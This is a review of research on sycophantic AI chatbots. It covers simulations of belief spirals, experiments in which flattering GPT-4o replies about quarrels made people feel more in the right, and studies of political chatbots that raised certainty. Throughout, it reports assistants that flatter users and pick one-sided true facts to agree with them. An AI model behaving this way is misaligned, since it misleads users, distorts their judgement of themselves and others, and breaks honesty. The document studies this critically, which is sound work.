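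In the simulations, half the users of a constantly flattering chatbot end up certain of the truth, and Chandra and colleagues report that a user who starts out more confident in the truth is less likely to spiral. These results contradict *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University commentary on the research, which describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism".

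### When the chatbot may only tell the truth

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up, which developers try to do by having it look up and cite sources. Chandra and colleagues tested this remedy by simulating a chatbot that had to report one of two true facts but still chose the more flattering one. Spirals became rarer, but their rate still rose with π.

When the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful flatterer can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports that view, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When the user states the true view, the flatterer reports a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²).

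At a 50% belief, these two effects average 40%, the same as for the impartial chatbot, and she tends to drift towards the truth. But the more she believes the falsehood, the more often she states it. Once she is more than about 71% sure of it, over half of what she hears supports it, and she tends to drift further from the truth. If she starts at 50%, hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones will take her past that point. If the chatbot flatters in every round, roughly 15% of users end up 99% sure of the falsehood, although everything they have heard is true.

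The model arguably understates how much honesty helps, because it requires only that the chatbot's statements be true, which is a weaker requirement than a fair summary of the evidence. Each round offers only two equally strong facts, and the chatbot never gives context. A real assistant would be much less misleading if it had to say how rare alarming cases are whenever it reported one.

### When the user knows it may flatter

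Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a correct understanding of the chatbot's strategy. She does not know the sycophancy rate, so she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In each round, she updates her beliefs about the claim and the chatbot together. If the facts it presents keep matching the view she has just stated, she infers that it flatters a lot and gives less weight to what it reports.

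This protects the informed user very well. The paper's text does not give the exact rates, but PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports that the vertical axis of the charts runs to 0.015 for informed users and to 0.6 for naive ones, so at most about 1.5% of informed users spiralled at any sycophancy rate. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) reports a re-simulation of the model in which about 45% of naive users and practically no informed users spiralled at a high sycophancy rate.

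At flattery rates from 0.1 to 0.5, an informed user still spirals slightly more often than she would with an impartial chatbot, and the difference is statistically significant. At higher rates, the flattery is so frequent that she notices it, and spirals become rarer again. Oddly, a flattering chatbot limited to true facts is more dangerous to an informed user than one that invents facts, probably because a selection of true facts leaves fewer statistical traces. Experiments are needed to show whether warnings have similar effects on real people.

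Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor selects evidence. The selection can change how often the judge's belief in guilt is strong enough to convict, without changing the judge's average belief.

A user can avoid false certainty and still not learn the truth. An informed user who realises that her chatbot constantly flatters her ignores it and stays at 50%, while a user of an impartial chatbot would have learned the answer. Konigsberg adds a second conversation to the model, in which the user talks to a friend who trusts her. He finds that informed users pass on 85% to 95% as much "contagion" as naive ones. But he defines contagion as the difference between what the friend believes and what the friend would have believed if the user had talked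 to an impartial chatbot. A user who has learned nothing, and so has little to teach her friend, therefore counts as contagious. Some of what Konigsberg calls transmitted bias is probably missing information, which is a real but different harm.

### How ideal is the ideal Bayesian?

Chandra and colleagues describe their results for "ideal Bayesians" as an upper bound on how well people could resist spiraling. They argue that if even a perfect reasoner spirals, we should not be surprised when humans do.

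The argument depends on which user we mean. The naive user applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but the probabilities she puts into it are wrong because they rest on a false description of her source. Her reasoning is ideal in the sense that her beliefs fit together, and it shows that a spiral can happen without laziness, wishful thinking or faulty logic. But she has ruled out flattery completely, so nothing could ever make her suspect it. Even if a view were true, an impartial chatbot would give 20 facts in a row supporting it in only about one in 27,000 conversations. Most people would start to wonder about the chatbot long before the twentieth fact, and so would an ideal reasoner who had left open the possibility of flattery.

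The informed user is ideal in the fuller sense, so if her model of the source is correct, she must be right at least 99% of the times she becomes 99% sure. This means that if she starts at 50%, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. The simulated rates of this error are consistent with that limit.

The simulated user is nearly safe when she has the right model of the chatbot, so the dramatic figures apply only to the naive user, who has the wrong one. A real person who reasons less well than the naive user but judges character better could easily do better than she does, so her results don't set an upper limit on human resistance. Chandra and colleagues are right that informed users are not completely immune. They also quote a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users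 is a million people. But the simulation's percentages depend on a threshold and parameters that the researchers chose arbitrarily, so multiplying them by the number of ChatGPT users would not give a reliable count of the people affected.

Their work is also only loosely based on real chatbots. They take 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of the sycophancy rate in leading models, citing SycEval, a 2025 study. Batista and Griffiths cite the same study for a rate of 58.2%, but add that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

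### Do people take agreement at face value?

People may be closer to the informed user than to the naive one. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how well AI models resist persuasion, cites research in which a Bayesian model that accounts for an adviser's motives best described how people weigh advice. It also cites work in which listeners were less alert to speakers who anticipated how their words would be interpreted. Neither finding shows what motives people attribute to a chatbot, and many people may think it has none.

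The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is the biggest empirical challenge to the models. In it, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after a short chat with one of two versions of an assistant. The baseline version imitated ordinary consumer chatbots, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The other version had extra instructions to build participants' confidence in their leaning, which raised the share to 77%.

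The baseline assistant brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between people who decided alone. If people had taken this one-sided advice at face value, the two groups should have ended up further apart, as 82.3% of the 249 researchers surveyed predicted. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without any chat. The extra sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their initial leaning, but the useful content of the advice offset it.

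This is consistent with Bayes' rule. Someone who leans one way has probably already thought of the arguments for that side, so the 38% of considerations that pointed the other way were more likely to be new. They may also have carried more weight because the assistant usually agrees, like the "You were wrong" in the example of the quarrel. The researchers suggest that participants may have adjusted for flattery, much as an employer discounts good grades from a school that gives everyone an A. Their data do not distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the assistant mentioned things people had overlooked.

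Participants still became more certain of their answers after talking to the baseline assistant, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct solution and 0.12 on tasks that depended on their own preferences. On the tasks with a correct solution, their errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the added confidence was justified. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. This is the closest the experiment comes to confirming the models, since the additional flattery raised confidence without improving accuracy.

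The contrast with the rule-discovery puzzle probably arises because the assistant controlled less of the evidence in the decision tasks. Participants in the puzzle had only the sequences it selected, while those in the decision tasks had a full description of the problem, and the assistant gave them arguments on both sides without being asked. The models probably fit best when nearly everything a user learns about a question comes from one assistant, and its replies rarely include anything against his view.

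### Memory, outside evidence and the wish to be right

Chandra and colleagues model a user with perfect memory, whose current belief reflects the full weight of every fact she has heard. Each round also gives her new, independent facts, whereas real conversations often repeat the same argument in different words. A user with perfect memory would give the repetition no weight, but a forgetful one might count it again, which would speed up a spiral. Forgetting could also slow a spiral if an early run of flattering replies faded from memory.

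The simulated user also never hears from anyone else. In the model, 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it give odds of about 130 to 1 in its favor. One piece of outside evidence that is 100 times more likely if the belief is false would bring those odds almost back to even. A frank friend, a failed test or a visit to the doctor can therefore undo a long run of flattery, if the user still trusts that evidence.

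Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a term for evidence to a different kind of model, which also includes the user's liking for flattery. They describe belief by H, the logarithm of the odds on the delusional view, so that H is 0 when the user is undecided. For a user with no initial bias, and before any evidence comes in, H changes over time as follows:

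rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh H

The second term pulls the user back towards indecision, and r measures how strongly. In the first term, a is the strength of the chatbot's echo multiplied by the user's love of flattery. A slight leaning fades if a is less than 2r, but if a exceeds 2r, it grows until it settles at a confident belief. Reliable evidence adds a steady push towards the truth and can change the user's mind if it is strong enough. In this model, however, the chatbot retrieves that evidence, and when it picks sources to suit the user, those sources reinforce the user's leaning instead.

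Ghosh and colleagues have no human data, and the runaway growth of belief in their model comes from the feedback term they put into the equation. They also use a single measure for how much the user loves flattery and whether she is aware of it, with a low value standing for an informed user. The model therefore cannot represent someone who knows that an assistant is flattering her and enjoys it anyway.

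The two Bayesian models leave out enjoyment. The users they model want only to find out what is true, so an irrelevant compliment has no effect on them. That may be a fair simplification for number puzzles and economic decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the share of supporting arguments predicted changes in people's choices better than agreement did, and flattering language was the weakest predictor.

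The simplification is much less plausible when the belief is about the user himself. The same paper cites research in which people sometimes gave more credence to good news than to bad. In terms of Bayes' rule, the man who quarrelled with his sister might use a ratio of 9 for "You were right" but dismiss "You were wrong" as a misunderstanding. He could know how often the assistant flatters people and still make an exception for what it tells him.

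## How flattery changes people's judgement of their own conduct

The most direct evidence that AI flattery affects how people judge themselves comes from experiments about quarrels. In three preregistered experiments published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues showed 2,405 people in the United States either flattering or critical replies about a dispute, then asked participants how right they had been and whether they should make amends. Those who got flattery felt more in the right and less obliged to apologise. It is less clear how much of the difference came from the flattery, because the other participants got criticism rather than a neutral reply.

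### Imagined disputes and real ones

In two of the experiments, participants read one of four stories adapted from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined that they were the person telling it. In one, a man announces at a family Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, and his brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, can't stop crying. In another, a mother calls her sister delusional for expecting her 16-year-old daughter to cook dinner. Forum users had judged all four storytellers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had cleared them.

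The flattering reply was GPT-4o's own answer, which told the expectant father that he was not in the wrong and should not feel guilty. To get a critical reply, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite this answer to reach the opposite verdict, using a human commenter's arguments. Participants read one of the two, chosen at random, and wrote a message to the other person in the story. They then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been, and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The average of the last three ratings measured their willingness to make amends.

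The preprint's third experiment used real quarrels. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and kept those who had experienced something "very similar" to one of four minor conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. The final 800 each discussed their own quarrel with GPT-4o over eight turns. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the rest. They instructed both versions to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it. Any difference in willingness to make amends is therefore unlikely to come from the critical version recommending an apology.

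### The size of the difference

The table shows how the flattered participants differed from the criticised ones, in points on the 1–7 scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39), about 62% higher | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03), about 28% lower |
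| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88), about 43% higher | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71), about 21% lower |
| Eight-turn chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26), about 25% higher | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22), about 10% lower |

The points are easier to interpret than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 6, the 62% would become about 89%.

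The live chat is the best guide to ordinary life because people were judging something they had done. Its intervals imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to make amends, so whether people received flattery or criticism affected how right they felt much more than how willing they were to make amends. The published percentages imply that this willingness averaged about 4.4 after flattery and 4.9 after criticism, so even the flattered participants leaned slightly towards making amends.

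The implied averages for feeling in the right were between 5.1 and 5.3 for flattered participants in all three experiments. For criticised participants, they were about 3.3 and 3.6 in the imagined disputes, but 4.2 in the live chat. The gap between the groups was smaller in the live chat mainly because criticised participants felt more in the right there. Perhaps people accept criticism of a character in a story more easily than criticism of themselves.

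The messages from the imagined disputes show the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in them, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody sent the messages. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages partly record the same judgement again.

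### Tone and labels

The two experiments with imagined disputes also tested whether the style or supposed author of a reply mattered. In one, half the replies had a neutral tone and half sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". Tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The preprint gives an interval of −0.51 to 0.38 points for how much a warm tone changed flattery's effect on feeling in the right. Tone could therefore have had a modest influence, but small compared with flattery's effect of about two points.

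In the other, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, although an AI had written them all. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly. Their moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and goodwill, was 1.09 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.47). But the effect of flattery on their judgement of the dispute did not differ significantly between the two labels. Knowing that a reply came from an AI, and trusting it less, did not noticeably protect people from this effect.

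That result also suggests that the same words from a human would have had a similar effect. If AI flattery is a bigger problem than human flattery, that is probably because assistants flatter more often and are always available.

### Trust, and the appearance of fairness

In the live chat, participants rated the flattering assistant higher on every measure. They scored it 0.46 points higher for reply quality, 0.43 for performance trust (whether it seemed capable and dependable) and 0.45 for moral trust. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher, or about 13%.

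Some of this preference may be a dislike of being condemned, especially in a cold tone. The preprint's coefficients for the first imagined-dispute experiment imply that a flattering reply earned 0.61 points more moral trust than a critical one when both were neutral in tone, and about the same when both were warm. The gap in willingness to return shrank from 0.83 points with neutral replies to 0.26 with warm ones. Only the change in moral trust remained significant in the published analysis after correction for the number of outcomes, so this pattern is tentative. It suggests that an adviser may lose little trust by criticising in a friendly way, although the flattering assistant in the live chat kept its lead over a critic instructed to be polite.

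Whether people prefer flattery also depends on the alternative. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants could compare a more sycophantic assistant with an ordinary one, and they did not prefer the more sycophantic one. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most participants chose flattery even though they could have had a neutral assistant, so people don't choose flattery only to avoid criticism.

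Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". "Frequently" overstates the result for the live chat, where, according to the preprint, only 7% of participants' written reflections on the flattering assistant contained such remarks. The figure for the critical assistant was 8%, which was not significantly different. Participants were about equally likely to volunteer that their assistant was fair whether it had been instructed to acquit every user or to condemn every user. The researchers counted only what people chose to mention, so these figures do not show how many participants thought their assistant was fair.

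In the experiment with human and AI labels, flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, with interaction coefficients of 0.72 for feeling in the right and −0.52 for making amends. But agreement with the adviser may explain this result, because people tend to call an adviser objective when they agree with it. Those who accepted being told they were in the right would rate both themselves and the adviser highly, while those who accepted criticism would rate the adviser highly and themselves low. This would produce the same pattern even if perceived objectivity had no influence.

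### Leaving out the other person

Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by narrowing the user's attention. A reply that concentrates on the user's feelings and good intentions contains little about the other person in the quarrel. The user then thinks less about that person's hurt and sees less reason to make amends. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which self-focused thinking made people less inclined to make amends.

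The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether each reply in the live chats mentioned another person and whether it considered that person's point of view. Two human annotators checked a sample of the labels and mostly agreed with them. The flattering assistant mentioned other people less often, and fewer than 10% of its replies considered someone else's perspective. The critical assistant considered other perspectives much more often.

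This shows that the replies differed, but not that the difference changed anyone's judgement. An assistant instructed to call the user's behaviour unacceptable can hardly avoid mentioning whom it hurt. A better test would give some participants a reply that takes their side and also describes the other person's feelings, then check whether flattery has a smaller effect.

A three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some support for the idea that flattery changes how people judge their own conduct. Advice from a flattering assistant was more self-focused and less prosocial than advice from either a neutral or a challenging one. In a separate experiment, however, the researchers found no sign that users became worse at taking the other person's perspective.

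### Flattery or criticism?

The gap between flattered and criticised participants could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Participants in the live chat rated their conduct only after the conversation, so their starting point is unknown. Flattery would explain the whole gap if people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 4.2, and criticism would explain it if they would have averaged 5.2.

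Press reports tend to present a difference between groups as a change in individuals. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a single interaction with a sycophantic model "reduced participants' willingness to apologize or actively resolve conflicts by up to 28%". That figure is the difference between two groups in the imagined disputes, and nobody measured whether any participant became less willing.

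Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They explain that a neutral condition is hard to design because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Their comparison is also useful in practice, because a frank adviser would tell someone when he had behaved badly. The experiments show how differently he would judge himself after hearing that than after being flattered. But the harm measured this way may only be that he missed a correction, even if flattery didn't change his mind.

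The best available test is a preregistered study with 1,099 participants, which Ibrahim and colleagues report in a footnote to *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. A single conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral assistant did.

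To build neutral assistants for their main experiments, the team had GPT-4o write a reply without telling it whose side to take. They then used a second request to remove the remaining validation, because the model already tended to side with the user. Comparing affirming replies with these neutral ones measures the effect of affirmation better than comparing them with replies from an assistant that condemns everyone.

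The footnote gives no effect size or interval. If the 1,099 participants were split evenly between two assistants, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17. A large effect on blame or perspective-taking is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone undetected.

However, the study measured something slightly different from the *Science* experiments. A man can become surer that he behaved well without blaming his sister more, for instance if he concludes that the quarrel was a misunderstanding. The footnote gives no results for how right participants felt or whether they wanted to make amends.

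Both assistants may have seemed approving, in which case comparing them would understate the effect of affirmation. But in another of the team's experiments, with 391 participants, people rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for recognising their strengths and validating them (d = 0.73), and for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39).

In the three-week study, participants with the flattering assistant felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging assistant, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Without the neutral group, the result would have suggested that flattery makes people more certain, when much of the difference could have come from the challenging assistant making them less certain.

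This evidence makes it likely that criticism accounts for a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, though nobody can yet say how much. An experiment could measure this by comparing flattering, neutral and critical assistants with a group that talked to no assistant, using the original questions about being right and making amends. Two similar studies address different questions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) uses the same eight-turn format, but all of its 2,800 participants talked to a flattering assistant. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) includes neutral replies to conflicts at work and in private life, but it mainly measures how sycophantic people find the replies.

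### Were the flattered participants wrong?

Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy can "distort" people's judgement, which is a stronger claim than saying it changes their judgement. For the imagined disputes, the standard of correct judgement is the verdict of a Reddit forum, whose users may be harsher than other people or have different norms. The four posts were also ones on which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed, which could have favoured borderline cases. Many reasonable people might side with the mother who defended her daughter, for example.

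Flattery may not explain every case in which GPT-4o judged someone not to be at fault. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, points out that models are very sensitive to how a question is worded. The article cites research in which changing the pronouns or tone of a story about someone's conduct could reverse a model's verdict. This matters more for how we describe the replies than for their effect on readers, who saw a favourable verdict whatever caused it.

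The live chats had no outside verdict. The researchers looked for ambiguous conflicts in which either side could reasonably be defended. Some of the participants whom the assistant criticised had probably done nothing wrong. A lower rating is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and people are right not to apologise when they don't owe anyone an apology.

There is still a good argument that at least one group's judgement was distorted, although the experiment does not show which. The researchers fixed each assistant's verdict before giving it any details of the quarrel, so the verdict was no evidence about who was right and should not have changed anyone's mind. Yet the two groups, which random assignment had made alike on average, ended up a full point apart. Some of the assistants' arguments may have deserved weight, but two assistants that always argue for opposite conclusions can't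 both describe a quarrel fairly.

The choice of human standard also led to an exchange in *Science*. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, in a letter of 16 July 2026 titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions their interpretation. Meng argues, in passages quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, since humans flatter too. He also warns that less sycophantic assistants might seem less empathetic and be harder to use.

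In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, often all at once. They chose the judgements of people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect AI to be similarly neutral. They leave open whether the judgements of friends and relatives would have been closer to those of the models.

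Meng's objection is less serious for the experiments on people than for the claim that AI flatters more than humans do, because participants received a flattering or critical reply regardless of what a typical friend might have said. But the objection does affect what the results imply. A flattering assistant only adds to the approval a user would have received if his friends would have taken his side anyway, but it deprives him of a useful objection if he consults it instead of a frank friend.

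Simanaitis reports that Cheng and colleagues also respond on the role of emotional validation, saying that they separated sycophancy from a warm, friendly style and found that the style did not explain the effects. But even the flattering replies in a neutral tone contained emotional validation, such as telling the expectant father not to feel guilty. The experiment therefore shows that a friendly style is not responsible, but not whether clearing people of blame or comforting them does more to change their judgement.

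### From the experiment to ordinary behaviour

The flattering assistant in the live chats followed special instructions, so it may have flattered more than the assistants people normally use. To check this, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply in the conversations without those instructions. Both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering assistant's than to the critical one's. However, the conversations already contained the experimental assistants' replies, which could have influenced the new ones. In the same team's survey of models, most replies to advice questions took no explicit side, whereas the experimental assistants had instructions to take one. Ordinary users may therefore receive less flattery in a single conversation than the participants did.

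GPT-4o is also several generations old. Its age matters more for estimates of how often assistants flatter than for the effect on people, since a sentence that clears someone of blame should have much the same effect whichever model writes it. A bigger difference is that ordinary assistants mix affirmation with useful information. This may be why advice weakened people's initial leanings in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even on moral tasks. That finding does not contradict the results of Cheng and colleagues, because the tasks did not ask people to judge their own past behaviour in a quarrel.

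The experiments also did not observe whether anyone apologised. Participants said what they *should* do about making amends, and their answers were partly a moral judgement and partly an intention. Someone who has just concluded that he did nothing wrong will naturally answer that he should not apologise. The quarrels discussed in the live chat were also in the past, so some participants may already have made up.

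People often fail to do what they say they should, so a half-point difference in these answers could mean a much smaller difference in behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) suggests that people may like advice without acting on it when their choices have real consequences, although it compared AI advice with human advice, not flattery with criticism. To find out whether flattery stops people from apologising, researchers would have to recruit people in the middle of a quarrel and follow up with both sides.

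## How flattery changes confidence in one's opinions and abilities

When people show an assistant an opinion, an essay or some code, flattery could leave them too sure of their beliefs or abilities. But researchers use "overconfidence" for several different errors, so an experiment that finds one of them is not evidence for the others.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) set out to separate three definitions of overconfidence in the psychological literature. Suppose Ana takes a ten-question quiz and gets five answers right, which puts her in the middle of her class.

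- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one really did. Ana believes she got seven right.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high in comparison with others. Ana believes she beat 80% of the class, when she beat about half.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Ana estimates the lengths of ten rivers by giving a range for each. She is 90% sure of every range, but only five contain the true length.

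Ana's performance on the rivers is normal. Moore and Healy report that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, fewer than half contain the right answer.

Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. After a hard task, people tend to overestimate their score but think they did worse than others, and after an easy one they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this by how little people know. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a rough impression of his own score and an even rougher idea of everyone else's, so he pulls both estimates back towards what he expected beforehand:

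estimate = w × score expected beforehand + (1 − w) × impression of how it went

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger for other people's scores than for one's own. Suppose it is 0.5 for oneself and 0.75 for others. Ben expected everyone to score 5, but the quiz was hard, and he and his classmates all scored 3. Even if his impression is accurate, he will estimate 4 for himself and 4.5 for the others, so he overestimates his own score but still thinks he is below average.

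Moore and Healy did not study flattery, but their formula shows how it could affect self-assessment. If an assistant praises Ben's answers and he takes the praise at face value, his impression might rise from 3 to 7. He would then estimate 6 for himself and 5.5 for the others, overestimating his score by three points and placing himself above average. Experiments would be needed to show whether real users react this way.

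Each kind of overconfidence also needs its own evidence. To detect overestimation, researchers compare people's estimates of their scores with their real scores. To detect overplacement, they also need to know how others did. People show overprecision when they are wrong more often than their confidence implies. Moore and Healy point out that a common survey question, "How sure are you that this answer is right?", mixes overestimation with overprecision. Many political opinions are harder to test because there is no established correct answer to compare them with.

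### Political conversations with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on flattery and opinions, in which 3,285 participants had short conversations with chatbots about politics. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly balanced, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost. When Hedrih wrote in January 2026, the work was a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed.

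| Experiment | Participants | Models | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | GPT-4o | A discussion of gun control |
| 2 | 1,019 | GPT-5 | The same design with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare |
| 3 | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | Whether one-sided facts or validation causes the effects |

In the first two experiments, the researchers divided participants into four groups. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, another to a chatbot instructed to question those views, and a third to a chatbot with no special instructions. The control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their position on the issue and how certain they were of it.

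The flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones did the opposite. According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), a review for the site Tech Policy Press, flattery raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, and disagreement lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small. Assuming answers had a standard deviation of 15 to 25 points, the two effects of flattery would correspond to a Cohen's d of 0.1 to 0.3.

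Unlike the experiments on quarrels, this one had a control group, which can help separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. If both extremity figures are differences from that group, flattery accounts for slightly more than half of the 5-point gap between the two instructed chatbots, and disagreement accounts for the rest.

But the control group talked about pets, so it differed from the flattered group in topic as well as in flattery. Discussing gun control for a few minutes might itself make people surer of their views. However, another group discussed the political issue with a model that had no special instructions, and Iyer reports that this did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Discussing the issue with a chatbot was therefore probably not enough to produce the effect.

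Iyer takes this to mean that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in that experiment. But a default model may flatter its users without making their opinions more extreme. In all 30 tasks in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the ordinary assistant was more likely to flatter participants than to criticise them, yet it weakened their initial leanings.

The third experiment tested which part of flattery changes opinions. The researchers split both the flattering and the disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only affirmed or objected. Participants ended up with more extreme opinions after flattery than after disagreement when the chatbots supplied facts, but Iyer reports no difference when they didn't. Validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation, while the choice of facts seems to have changed their opinions. This fits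 the finding by Batista and Griffiths that examples chosen to suit a user's idea can inflate certainty.

Participants viewed the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both kinds had instructions to take a side. The naive user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues makes the same mistake.

It is harder to say whether the extra certainty was overconfidence, because an opinion on gun control can't be marked as correct. But the chatbot supported each participant's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of gun control in opposite directions, and they can't both have moved closer to the right answer.

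### Feeling better than average

Rathje and colleagues also asked participants how they compared with the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Flattering chatbots inflated these ratings (overplacement). This is the most direct experimental evidence that flattery can change how people see their own abilities as well as their opinions. The abstract gives the direction of this effect but not its size.

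The effect is odd because a short conversation about healthcare or abortion contains little information about anyone's intelligence, and even less about how it compares with other people's. Participants may have reasoned that if an impartial chatbot accepted their arguments, they must be fairly bright. Or the conversation may have put them in a good mood and led them to rate everything about themselves a little higher. A good mood would presumably fade within hours, but a changed view of their own intelligence might last.

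No one tested how intelligent or empathetic the participants were. But as with the quarrels, random assignment had made the groups alike on average, so at least one group must have misjudged itself.

Flattery probably adds to an existing error in how people rate themselves on these traits. The flattered group could be the more accurate one if people normally rated themselves too low, but Moore and Healy's review makes that unlikely. People do rank themselves too low at difficult things such as juggling or riding a unicycle, but the most impressive findings of overplacement (ranking oneself too high) come from easier, everyday domains, including driving and getting along with others. Empathy surely resembles getting along with others more than it resembles juggling. Some encouragement might make self-assessment more accurate for a beginner in a difficult subject who thinks everyone else finds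 it easy.

### Policy discussions with four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain found much weaker effects. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and randomly assigned each of 200 American participants to one version. Two were the default model and the accuracy-first version described earlier. The third was mildly flattering and could raise concerns gently, while the fourth was strongly flattering and was told never to say that the user was wrong. The instructions strongly affected the model. When simulated users pressed it for wrong answers, only 8.7% of the strongly flattering version's final answers were correct.

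Participants discussed three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated their opinion and their confidence on five-point scales before and after each discussion, which lasted 3.4 exchanges on average.

| Assistant | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
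| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly flattering | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The figures are shares of discussions. Opinions changed about equally often with all four assistants, and the average change in confidence did not differ significantly either (p = 0.298). Confidence rose by 0.38 points overall, but no group discussed the proposals without AI, so the rise may come from thinking about a topic for a few minutes.

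The frequency of opinion changes does not show their direction. Participants with the accuracy-first assistant moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than those with the default one (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56). If most of them had initially favoured the proposals, the assistant was talking them out of their views, but Naveed and Fain caution that their measure does not establish this.

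The last column has attracted most of the attention because Naveed and Fain mention it in their abstract. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% with the default one. After adjustment for differences such as topic and initial confidence, the odds of a fall were 5.1 times as high with the accuracy-first assistant. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.9 to 13.6, because there were only about 20 falls with the accuracy-first assistant and 5 with the default one, out of roughly 150 discussions each.

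Running 20 tests at the usual threshold of p = 0.05 produces about one false alarm on average even if there are no real effects, so statisticians adjust p-values upwards when a study has many outcomes. The difference between the accuracy-first and default assistants remained significant after a correction for comparing four assistants in pairs (p = 0.0065). The overall test of whether the four differed in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after a correction across outcomes (p = 0.056). That result is still suggestive, since 0.056 is too close to 0.05 to treat it as a failure.

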